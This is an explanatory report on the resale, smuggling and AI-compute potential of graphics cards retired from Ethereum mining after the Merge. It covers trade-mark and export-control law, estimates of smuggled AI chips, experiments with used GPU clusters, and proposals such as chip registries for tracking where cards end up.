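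- **Parallel import** means bringing genuine goods into a country outside the maker's authorised channels. It is often legal. Where it isn't, the person who objects is usually the owner of the brand.
- **Evasion of import rules** means hiding or misdescribing goods to avoid a tax or a ban on used products. It breaks the law of the country the goods enter.
- **Breach of export controls** means sending goods to a country or customer that a government, usually the American one, has put off limits. The country receiving the goods may be glad to have them.

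### How far a maker can control resale

Under the legal rule called "exhaustion", a maker's rights over an item end once the maker has sold it. In the United States, a sale anywhere in the world normally has this effect. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a publisher could not use its copyright to stop a student from reselling textbooks in America that his family had bought cheaply in Thailand. Four years later, in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, the court decided the same for patents. Lexmark had sold printer cartridges, some of them abroad, and sued a company that was importing and reselling refilled ones. A graphics card contains both patented circuits and copyrighted firmware, so both rulings matter to someone importing used cards.

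Trade marks give makers more control. American courts can block genuine imports that differ materially from the version sold in the United States. In *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947), the main case on rebuilt goods, the Supreme Court let a firm that reconditioned old spark plugs keep the Champion name on them if it clearly marked them as repaired or used. The Court added that some repairs might be so extensive that the original name would mislead. A cleaned RTX 3080 should pass that test, but one rebuilt with 20 gigabytes of memory on a different circuit board might not.

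The European rule is stricter. A trade mark owner's rights end only when the goods are first sold within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The spectacle maker Silhouette sold 21,000 outdated frames to a Bulgarian firm before Bulgaria joined the EU. An Austrian chain then bought the frames and offered them for sale in Austria. In 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled that Silhouette still had its rights over them. In *Zino Davidoff* (2001), the court added that a maker's silence does not count as consent to import.

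If a miner in China bought a card there in 2021 and a German dealer now imports it to sell, the dealer may be infringing the brand owner's trade mark, even though the card is genuine. In a dispute, the dealer would usually have to prove that the card was first sold in Europe, so an honest trader would need the first-sale record. A private person selling one card is not trading commercially and faces little legal risk. Makers also have little reason to sue over cards worth a few hundred euros.

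### Taxes, bans and customs cases

Under a 1996 international agreement, most large economies charge no customs duty on computer parts, although the United States has since added tariffs on many Chinese goods. Importers who hide cards are therefore often avoiding value-added tax. China's rate is 13%, or about $73 on an RTX 3080 at its October 2022 eBay price of $562. Brazil never joined the agreement and has long charged 60% on most parcels of that value.

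Some countries also restrict used electronics, mainly to keep out other countries' waste. Vietnam bans imports of many used IT products, India requires a permit for many of them, and Brazil generally refuses to admit used consumer goods. China prohibits a list of used electrical and mechanical products. Whether a ban covers a graphics card can depend on the tariff code the importer chooses. These bans give sellers another reason to declare used cards as new, besides the higher price that presumably motivated the people behind Brazil's repainted cards.

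Since January 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in waste, has required the importing country's consent for shipments of any electronic waste. Working cards normally don't count as waste, but a pallet of dead ones could, even if a workshop wants them for parts.

Customs officers sometimes intercept graphics cards. In April 2021 Hong Kong customs seized about 300 of Nvidia's CMP cards from smugglers using a speedboat. In August 2022 the hardware press reported that Chinese customs had held 5,840 cards from the board maker XFX, worth about $3 million, over how the shipment was declared. In late 2023 officers on the Chinese side of the Hong Kong border found 70 cards in a load of live lobsters.

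These cases add up to about 6,200 cards, or at most 0.04% of the 15 to 20 million that lost their use in the Merge. The two larger ones happened before the Merge and involved new cards. The cases show that people smuggle graphics cards to avoid tax, but not how many ex-mining cards were smuggled.

### How the US measures a chip

American export controls depend mainly on how fast a chip can calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, printed the full entry for AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

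TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several sizes, its score is the highest that any of them gives. The maker must ignore any speed gained by skipping zeros ("sparsity").

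Nvidia lists the RTX 3090's peak as 142 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, so its TPP is 142 × 16 = 2,272. The RTX 4090's peak is 330.3 trillion, which gives 5,285. The RTX 4090 is therefore over the gaming-card threshold of 4,800, while the RTX 3090 is at less than half of it. Nvidia later made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

For data-centre chips the limits are lower, and they also depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Such a chip comes under control if it has:

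- a TPP of 4,800 or more,
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The table applies both sets of limits to six cards, using Nvidia's published speeds and chip sizes.

| Card | TPP | Density | Controlled if made for data centres? | Controlled as a gaming card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 1,037 | 2.6 | No | No |
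| RTX 3070 | 1,301 | 3.3 | No | No |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | 1,904 | 3.0 | No | No |
| RTX 3090 | 2,272 | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 2,560 | 4.1 | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes | Yes |

The RTX 3090 Ti was the fastest gaming card on sale before the Merge, and AMD's cards of the time score much lower, so no gaming card that mined ether on the main network reaches 4,800. Adding memory doesn't raise a card's score, because the formula only counts arithmetic, so an RTX 3080 with 20 gigabytes still scores 1,904.

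The RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti are exempt from control only because the limits below 4,800 apply solely to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Nvidia sold both as gaming cards. But workshops have fitted RTX 3090s with server coolers, and a dealer might advertise them to AI companies. It is unclear whether this would make them data-centre products. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* that the BIS had not taken an opportunity to explain the phrase. The rebuilt RTX 3080s that Tom's Hardware found were advertised for "turbo gaming", although their design suited servers. An RTX 3080 would be below the limits either way.

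### Which rule applied when

These US export controls did not exist when the first miners sold their cards in September 2022. The October 2022 version left gaming cards out of the stricter controls because they lack very fast connections to other chips. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (Arent Fox, 2022) describes a lighter class, created at the same time, for any chip that does at least 8 trillion operations a second. Nearly every recent gaming card falls into that class. An exporter can normally send such a card to China without a licence, unless they know it is going to the Chinese military or to a company on the Entity List, a US blacklist.

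*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the TPP formula and the density limits in November 2023, and the RTX 4090 was restricted from then on. The rule made an exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, for gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800. According to the National Law Review, the exporter tells the government about a planned sale to China, and the government decides within 25 days whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence.

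The rules have changed twice in 2026. In January the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging certain sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the Compute Law Blog, the policy covers direct exports from the United States of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip as an example.

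The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. It also restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's summary includes no new threshold for a single chip, so export restrictions on Merge-era gaming cards appear unchanged.

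Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the data-centre restriction begins at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or about 5,300 RTX 3090s, would reach that figure. But the restriction covers only chips on the controlled list, so a company could fill a data centre in Malaysia with used RTX 3090s and rent it to a Chinese customer without needing a licence for the cards.

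A dealer in Texas who sells 600 used RTX 3080s to an ordinary company in Shenzhen breaks no American chip rule. He must file an export declaration giving the goods' class, quantity and value, but it doesn't list serial numbers, and US law keeps it confidential. If the cards start from Canada or Kazakhstan, American officials may get no declaration. Most exports of ex-mining cards to China probably broke no rule, so they left no record of a violation.

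### Russia

The threshold makes no practical difference for Russia. Since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has required a licence to export anything on its control list to Russia. That includes the lighter class, which begins at 8 trillion operations a second and so covers an RTX 3060, which does about 100 trillion. It refuses nearly all such licences, though an exception for consumer devices can cover some sales to private individuals. The EU also bans exports of many kinds of computer equipment to Russia.

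The American rules cover later re-exports of a card as well as the first export. A dealer in Turkey who sends a used RTX 3080 on to Moscow can be breaking US law even if he has never been to the United States.

Russia, meanwhile, made the same trade easier. Until 2022, a brand owner could ask a Russian court to block genuine goods imported without its consent. After many foreign companies stopped selling in Russia, the government suspended this protection in March 2022 for products on an official list, which the industry ministry first published that spring. Importers can bring in listed goods from any country, as long as the goods are genuine and the maker once sold them somewhere. Russians call the scheme "parallel import". It is legal under Russian law, but many of the same shipments violate American export law.

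The table shows how the law treats one hypothetical lot, 500 used RTX 3080s that were first sold in China, in four destinations.

| Destination | Can the brand owner object? | Import rules | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually not, if the cards are unaltered and sold as used | Tariffs may apply | None |
| Germany | Yes, if a business resells them | Value-added tax | No licence |
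| Vietnam | Unlikely to matter if the cards can't enter | Possible ban on used goods | No licence for an ordinary buyer |
| Russia | Not if the product is on the official list | Encouraged | Licence required, usually refused |

The number of ex-mining cards that went to Russia is unknown. The country stopped publishing detailed customs figures in 2022, and reporting on smuggling there, such as Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026), mostly covers new and valuable technology.

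### Parcels and trading hubs

The simplest route is the post. A buyer abroad orders a card on a platform such as AliExpress, and the seller fills in a customs form, which requires only a short description and a value, such as "Computer part, $90", and no serial number. Until 2025 the United States admitted parcels worth up to $800 without duty and with very little paperwork, a limit that covered nearly every used card except the RTX 3090.

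Some of the rebuilt cards must have travelled this way. The RTX 3080 that Tom's Hardware described was listed on AliExpress, whose customers are mostly outside China, although the article said the rebuilt cards were "being sold exclusively in the Chinese domestic market". The listing doesn't show how many went abroad.

Bulk lots of ex-mining cards may pass through hubs such as Hong Kong, Dubai or Singapore, where traders combine goods from many sellers and split them up again, but this is largely a guess based on the electronics trade in general. The detailed evidence concerns AI chips. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual method. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears.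 Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country.

Traders can ship used gaming cards to China openly, so they have less need of a shell company. But when a trader at a hub mixes several lots, no one can match the cards he bought with the ones he sold.

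### Why trade statistics can't find them

Countries classify imports and exports with a shared set of codes, none of which is specific to used graphics cards. A card may be filed under computer parts or other computer units, depending on the country and the importer, and neither code separates new goods from used ones. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processor chips to represent AI chips and the code for other computer units to represent servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the first code and $35 billion under the second. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that such codes cover all kinds of chips, computers and parts.

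A million ex-mining cards at $300 each would be worth $300 million. If they had all crossed borders in 2023 and importers had declared them under the customs code with $35 billion in trade, they would have made up less than 1% of that trade, too little to distinguish from an ordinary change in demand for servers.

Trade statistics can reveal shipments of AI hardware because the sums are so large. Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Researchers can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the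 gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. About ten million used cards at $300 each would have to take the same route to leave a gap that size.

Records of individual shipments are more useful, because they can include a description of the goods. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes six shipments of Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre chips to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in all, that investigators found in such records. The investigators could search for restricted chips by name, but a search for "used VGA cards", a common trade name for used graphics cards, would find gamers' old cards along with miners', and would miss any lot the sender had called "computer parts".

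### How Epoch AI counted smuggled AI chips

In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought restricted AI chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first was to count chips alleged to have left the legal supply chain. Epoch listed every public allegation of diversion in 2024 and 2025 from court documents and the press, the smallest involving a student with six chips. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported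 at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For example, it treated the Megaspeed figure as anything from zero to 50,000 chips. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the others add up to about 190,000. Multiplying that by 0.8 for the accuracy of the reports and dividing by 0.25 for undetected smuggling gives about 610,000.

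The other method starts with the sellers in China, where dealing in these chips is legal. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

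The closeness of the two medians is limited support for the estimate, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence and both methods rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch's figure for the share of smuggling that comes to light is mostly a judgement, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch gives the range as 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. Still, Epoch states its assumptions, and its overall estimate fits with earlier ones. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

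Nobody has made such an estimate for ex-mining cards. Epoch's first method couldn't produce one because it relies on accusations, and prosecutors have no reason to charge somebody for sending an RTX 3080 to China. Ex-mining cards also attract less attention because they are worth less. One case on Epoch's list concerns about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million. The same number of RTX 3090s would have cost about $4.5 million at the eBay price just after the Merge.

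The seller-based method could work in principle with a count of dealers and an estimate of how much each one sells abroad. But sellers are hard to count because anyone with an old PC can be one, and a dealer on Xianyu may never ask whether a customer will resell a card locally or abroad. The closest figure to a dealer's volume, the Chinese factory manager's monthly total, is a count of cards dismantled rather than cards sold abroad.

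## How much AI computing can the resold cards do?

In theory, the ex-mining cards that still work in late 2026 can do about as much arithmetic as 340,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or a little under 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. This figure includes cards that miners kept, because the number they sold is unknown. In practice, the cards run small AI models fairly well but are very poor at running or training large ones.

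### Converting mining cards into H100s

The calculation multiplies the number of working cards by their average speed, then divides by the speed of an H100. The usual unit of speed is the teraflop, a trillion arithmetic operations a second. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built an AI cluster from old data-centre cards, list the H100 at 989 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. Ten million mining cards averaging 40 teraflops would therefore equal

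10,000,000 × 40 ÷ 989 ≈ 404,000 H100s.

The right average depends on which models miners owned. The table uses the makers' published speeds.

| Card | Memory | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | Cards needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 142 | 7 |
| RTX 3080 | 10 GB | 119 | 8 |
| RTX 3070 | 8 GB | 81 | 12 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 8 GB | 65 | 15 |
| RX 5700 XT | 8 GB | 19.5 | 51 |
| GTX 1660 Super | 6 GB | 10 | 99 |
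| RX 580 | 8 GB | 6.2 | 160 |

The RTX cards are so much faster because they have tensor cores, circuits that only multiply the large tables of numbers in AI models. Ethereum mining didn't use them. An RX 580 mined ether about half as fast as an RTX 3070, but it does 16-bit arithmetic less than a tenth as fast.

McDonald recorded which cards miners were managing with the HiveOS program in mid-November 2021. Nvidia made 55% of them and AMD the rest. The RTX 3070 accounted for 17% of the Nvidia cards, and the 8-gigabyte RX 580 for a third of AMD's. The mix and speeds of the other cards have to be guessed. If half of the other Nvidia cards were RTX models averaging 75 teraflops, the other half were GTX models averaging 8, and AMD's other cards averaged 13, the average for all cards would be about 31 teraflops.

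The average could be 40 teraflops, since miners kept buying new cards for several months after November 2021. But 31 could also be too high, because Nvidia's 16-bit speeds for its gaming cards apply when the card also keeps its running totals in 16 bits. AI training normally needs more precise 32-bit totals, which halve the speed of a gaming card's tensor cores but don't slow an H100. With 32-bit totals, the same mix averages 19 teraflops.

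Some cards have also broken or been scrapped since the Merge, but nobody has measured how many. If 10% were lost each year, 64% would be left after four and a quarter years. An annual loss of 5% would leave 80%, and 15% would leave 50%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards at the Merge | 15 million | 17.5 million | 20 million |
| Share still working | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| Average speed (teraflops) | 15 | 30 | 45 |
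| Equivalent in H100s | 114,000 | 340,000 | 728,000 |

The low and high columns each assume that all three guesses were wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle.

### About 1% of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total would be about 39 million a year later.

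Another figure from Epoch leads to a similar answer. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of 44 million, although the 12 million may include sites still under construction.

The middle estimate for ex-mining cards is 0.9% of 40 million, with a range of 0.3 to 1.8%. These cards would add to the total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers only dedicated AI chips and uses 8-bit speeds. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit speeds doesn't change how RTX cards compare with the H100, because both run twice as fast at 8 bits. The RX 580 runs no faster at 8 bits, so it would count for half as much.

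The cards' share of the world's AI computing was larger a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, so it must have been around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. The cards would have been about 7% of that.

The surviving ex-mining cards have the computing capacity of 340,000 H100s. That is more than the largest AI data centre in the world had in June 2025, which was the equivalent of 300,000, according to Epoch AI. But the chip company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, in the form of Google's AI chips. At that rate, Broadcom takes about 16 days to ship as much capacity as all the surviving cards have.

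### What 128 old data-centre cards could do

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed leaves out their memory, their connections and the quality of their software. Cao and colleagues' experiment shows how much these can matter. They bought 128 used V100s, a data-centre card that Nvidia launched in 2017, installed them in second-hand servers and ran the cluster, which they called DumpsterCluster, for a year. It cost about $32,000 to build in 2024, and the same parts would have cost $22,000 in March 2026.

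A V100 does 125 teraflops, so the cluster should match 16 H100s on paper. The researchers tested the cluster with two versions of Llama, Meta's language model, and measured how many tokens, or pieces of words, it processed per second when given long texts.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 128 V100s | 223,936 tokens a second | 1,512 tokens a second |
| H100s | 29,343 (one chip) | 19,885 (eight chips) |
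| The cluster's worth in H100s | 7.6 | 0.6 |

With the small model, the cluster did about half the work expected from its arithmetic speed, and with the large model about a twenty-seventh. The true fractions may be slightly lower, because the researchers tested the H100s with an older version of the software.

The main reason for the difference is memory. Each V100 has 16 gigabytes, so four of them can easily hold the small model. The 128-card result is exactly 32 times the four-card result, which suggests that the researchers either ran 32 separate copies or multiplied the smaller result. Either way, the groups of four did not need to exchange data. The large model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the researchers had to spread its 80 layers over many cards, with each card passing its results to the next.

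Performance also depends on the type of work. On a set of real chatbot conversations, the cluster ran the small model at 21,500 tokens a second, compared with 44,000 for one B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

Cao and colleagues calculate that for the large model, the V100s deliver about three times as many tokens per dollar of purchase price as a system of eight B200s. The comparison is unfair because it counts only the V100 cards, at $60 each, but the full price of the B200 system. Including the V100s' servers and network reduces the advantage to about 10%. The V100s also used about 30 times as much electricity per token as H100s when running the large model.

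The cluster had eight hardware failures in a year, only one of which involved a used graphics card. The researchers had stress-tested the cards first and rejected the weak ones, so a random batch of mining cards would probably fail more often.

If ex-mining cards lost the same share of their rated speed as the V100s did, the middle estimate of 340,000 H100s would fall to about 160,000 for the small model and 13,000 for the large one. Even those numbers are optimistic, because V100s are much better suited to this work than gaming cards.

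### Memory, connections, electricity and owners

Most ex-mining cards have 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and workshops have enlarged only a small share of them.

 

A model with 70 billion parameters would need at least 18 cards with 8 gigabytes each, not counting the working memory for a conversation.

Those cards would have to exchange data. H100s in the same server can exchange 900 gigabytes a second, and the V100s in DumpsterCluster can exchange 300. Miners usually connected their cards through cheap adapters that carry about one gigabyte a second, because mining needs almost no communication between cards. DumpsterCluster's design needs a little over three gigabytes a second. A buyer can move the cards to a better motherboard, but cards in different homes are limited to the speed of their internet connections. A connection of 100 megabits a second is 72,000 times slower than the link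 between two H100s.

Electricity is a smaller problem for the newest cards than for the old ones. Seven RTX 3090s match one H100 on paper and can draw 2,450 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Matching it with RX 580s would take 160 cards and almost 30 kilowatts, which costs about $3 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If the 11 million surviving cards in the middle estimate drew 150 watts each, they would use 1.7 gigawatts. That is about a tenth of the 15.7 gigawatts that Epoch AI says 99 large AI data centres have available for computing. On paper, those data centres have more than 50 times the cards' computing capacity.

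The cards also belong to a huge number of people. By contrast, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 30 teraflops a card, matching 1,000 H100s on paper would take 33,000 mining cards, as many as about 2,000 average miners owned. A few large farms had that many in one place, but most cards were in much smaller groups even before miners started selling them.

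### Work that suits a single card

Small language models fit on these cards. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to 4 bits, which leaves room on an 8-gigabyte card for a conversation.

When a language model writes an answer, the card's memory speed matters more than its arithmetic speed. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, explains that a model reads a whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the card has to read the model from memory again. An RTX 3070 reads 448 gigabytes a second, so with a 4-gigabyte model it can write at most 112 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read. The limit for an RX 580 is 64 tokens a second.

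Miners chose cards with fast memory, so measuring the cards by memory speed gives a higher total. Each guess at Ethereum's puzzle required reading 8,192 bytes from memory, and the network made 874 trillion guesses a second just before the Merge. Together, 2.1 million H100s can read that much data from their memory each second. Subtracting 10 to 30% for specialised mining machines and 36% for cards lost since leaves the memory speed of about a million H100s. This calculation doesn't require estimating how many cards there were or which models.

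The figure of one million applies only when each card answers one person at a time. A data centre can read the model from memory once and use it to write the next token for dozens of users. A card with 8 gigabytes has little space for that many conversations.

Owners can also fine-tune small models, training an existing model further on their own examples. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. QLoRA, a method Dettmers and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the original model compressed and trains only a small set of added parameters. They used it to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte card. At the same ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 6 gigabytes.

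Fewer AI programs support the older cards. Nvidia dropped the GTX 10 series from its main programming tools in 2025, and AMD stopped supporting the RX 580 in its AI software years ago. Both can still run language models with other programs.

Training over ordinary internet connections has become more practical. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on contributors' computers around the world. These computers generated answers to maths and programming problems, and a separate group of machines used the answers to adjust the model. Prime Intellect started from a finished model and improved it only modestly. At two bytes per parameter, INTELLECT-2 takes up 64 gigabytes, so a contributor could run it on four RTX 3090s but not on one typical mining card.

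*Protocol Models* (Ramasinghe et al., 2025) addresses the memory problem by dividing a model's layers among low-end GPUs. It compresses the data passing between them by up to 99%. The model learned as well over connections of 80 megabits a second as it did over data-centre connections of 100 gigabits a second. This makes it more plausible that small cards could train a model together. But coordinating thousands of unreliable home computers is a much bigger task, and faster communication doesn't increase the cards' own computing speed.

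### Nvidia's restricted mining cards

Nvidia's mining-only CMP cards are harder to reuse. Xing tested the most powerful, the CMP 170HX, which cost $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021. It uses a cut-down version of the chip in the A100, the data-centre card that preceded the H100. Its memory is nearly as fast as the A100's but holds only 8 gigabytes.

AI programs constantly multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. Graphics chips normally do this with a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. On the 170HX, programs that used this instruction reached 0.39 teraflops with 32-bit numbers, about 1/32 of the chip's theoretical maximum. Xing tried a workaround, published by a blogger in 2023, that makes the card multiply and add in two separate steps. This raised the speed to about 6.2 teraflops, half the maximum.

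Even with the workaround, arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, which scientific programs need, stayed extremely slow, and the card's tensor cores apparently remained unusable. In some tests the card reached roughly 50 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, but it reached only 6.3 with PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models.

Xing then ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even with the workaround, the card processed prompts at 14 to 45% of the speed expected from its number of cores. With compressed versions of the model, it generated answers at 50 to 78% of the expected speed. Xing reports gains of more than threefold in the paper's abstract, but the largest improvement in prompt processing described in the text is 2.3-fold, and the workaround did not speed up prompt processing for uncompressed versions.

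These results come from one model of card, and other CMP cards use different chips. Xing divided Nvidia's reported CMP revenue by typical market prices and estimated that 460,000 to 640,000 CMP cards were sold, only around 3% of the cards that lost their use in the Merge. The true number may be higher, because market prices included resellers' markups.

### Where ex-mining cards do AI work

Hive, one of two Canadian mining companies that have disclosed what they did with their cards, said in 2023 that it had about 38,000 Nvidia cards suitable for AI and similar work. They were mainly professional models such as the RTX A4000 and A5000, whose 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory make them better suited to AI than most mining cards.

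A company that owns suitable cards may not use them all for AI. In the year to March 2025, Hive earned about $10 million from AI and other computing services. At $0.15 an hour, the typical rent for an RTX 3090 in early 2026, that equals a year's rent on about 7,700 cards running nonstop. Some of the money came from newer chips that had never mined ether.

Hut 8 reported a much smaller conversion. In late 2022 it said it had installed 180 former Ethereum cards at its data centre in Kelowna, British Columbia, to offer AI and graphics services. McDonald estimates that the company had bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards in 2021, so the 180 were less than 1% of them. Hut 8 had announced that purchase as an order for CMP cards, which may help explain why it converted so few. It used new H100s when it started a larger AI business in 2024.

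On the rental marketplace vast.ai, anyone can see which cards are on offer, how many are in each machine and roughly where the machine is, usually by country or region. Unlike sales records, these listings show where a card is running now, though the location can be wrong if the owner routes the connection through another country. A listing also doesn't show the card's serial number or whether it was ever used for mining, and it may disappear when the owner switches the machine off.

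Some cards moved from mining to AI without being sold. The American company Salad used to pay gamers to let their idle PCs mine ether. After the Merge, it began renting out the same kind of PCs for AI and other work. Salad has advertised tens of thousands of active graphics cards, but many are newer models that came out after mining ended.

Even if the marketplaces together listed 100,000 cards that had once mined ether, they would make up only 0.5 to 0.7% of the 15 to 20 million cards. Adding all of Hive's 38,000 cards and Hut 8's 180 would bring the total to at most 0.9%. The real share is probably lower, since many of the rented cards never mined and Hive did not use all of its cards for AI. These figures leave out private use, such as running a chatbot at home on a second-hand RTX 3060, because owners have no reason to report it.

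## Can the link between sale and location be restored?

Someone who runs a chatbot at home on a second-hand RTX 3060 has no reason to tell anyone where the card is. A government that wanted to know would have to give the owner a reason, or find the card without the owner's help. The table shows how four ways of doing this would work on ex-mining cards that have already been resold and on new gaming cards still in the shop.

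| Method | Ex-mining cards already resold | New gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with transfer reports | Only if owners come forward | Complete at first, then worse with every unreported sale |
| Marketplace reports of bulk listings | Only the next large sale, if it happens on a platform | Large resales on platforms |
| Location verification | Practically impossible | Possible if the maker builds it in and the card is online |
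| Power use and other physical signs | Large sites only | Large sites only |

### A registry that follows each chip

A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes how a chip registry could work. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark the chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. A government agency or other body would record each chip's number and owner, update the entry at every sale, and note when the chip is damaged or retired. Similar registries exist for nuclear material, shares and cars.

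Car registries work partly because it is illegal to drive an unregistered car on a public road. A graphics card works without being registered, so owners would need some other incentive, such as a refundable deposit. Suppose the first buyer paid an extra 5%, and the registry returned the money in five yearly instalments to whoever was then the registered owner. The owner of a $30,000 data-centre chip would get $300 a year for keeping the entry up to date. The owner of a $500 gaming card would get $5, which many people wouldn't bother to claim.

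Registering a new card would take little work, because board makers already give each card a serial number and many shops scan it. Recording later sales would take more. During the mining boom, manufacturers shipped about 49 million desktop cards a year. If each card were resold once and reporting the sale took five minutes, the reports for one year's cards would eventually take four million hours, or what 2,000 full-time employees work in a year. The registry would also need about 33 entries for average mining cards to cover as much computing power as one entry for an H100.

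A registry does have one advantage over the separate files of shops, platforms and dealers, in that a later owner can correct it after a gap. Dana's cash sale permanently left no way to trace her RTX 3080 through those files. With a registry, the man in Oregon could enter the card's number three sales later and make the entry for its present holder correct again, even if the mining farm was never recorded.

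No list exists of the cards that miners have already sold. A government could order everyone with an RTX 3080 to register it, but gamers also bought that model, and most owners can't tell whether their card was ever used for mining. Anyone with something to hide could ignore the order at little risk.

Rebuilding would also make new cards hard to track. If the registry identified cards by their serial labels, moving a chip to another board would leave the entry attached to the empty one. The chip's own number would probably survive the move, but Nvidia or the board maker would have to match it to the label at the factory, and the workshop would have to report the move. The Chinese factories that dismantled RTX 4090s would have had little reason to report it.

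### Asking marketplaces about bulk sales

A lighter rule would make platforms report anyone who lists more than, say, 100 graphics cards in a year, along with the models and the buyers. Lawmakers would have to extend the existing American rule on large sellers, which covers only new goods. The burden would be modest, since platforms already know who their larger sellers are, and the rule would not affect people who sell one old card.

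If such a rule had existed in 2022, it would have covered a miner who sold a thousand cards on eBay. But most cards never went through eBay, and a farm could have avoided the rule by selling to a dealer for a bank transfer or splitting its sales among a dozen accounts. Most of the resold cards now probably belong to people who own one or two, far below any sensible threshold. A search by model name could also miss rebuilt cards that workshops sell under a new brand.

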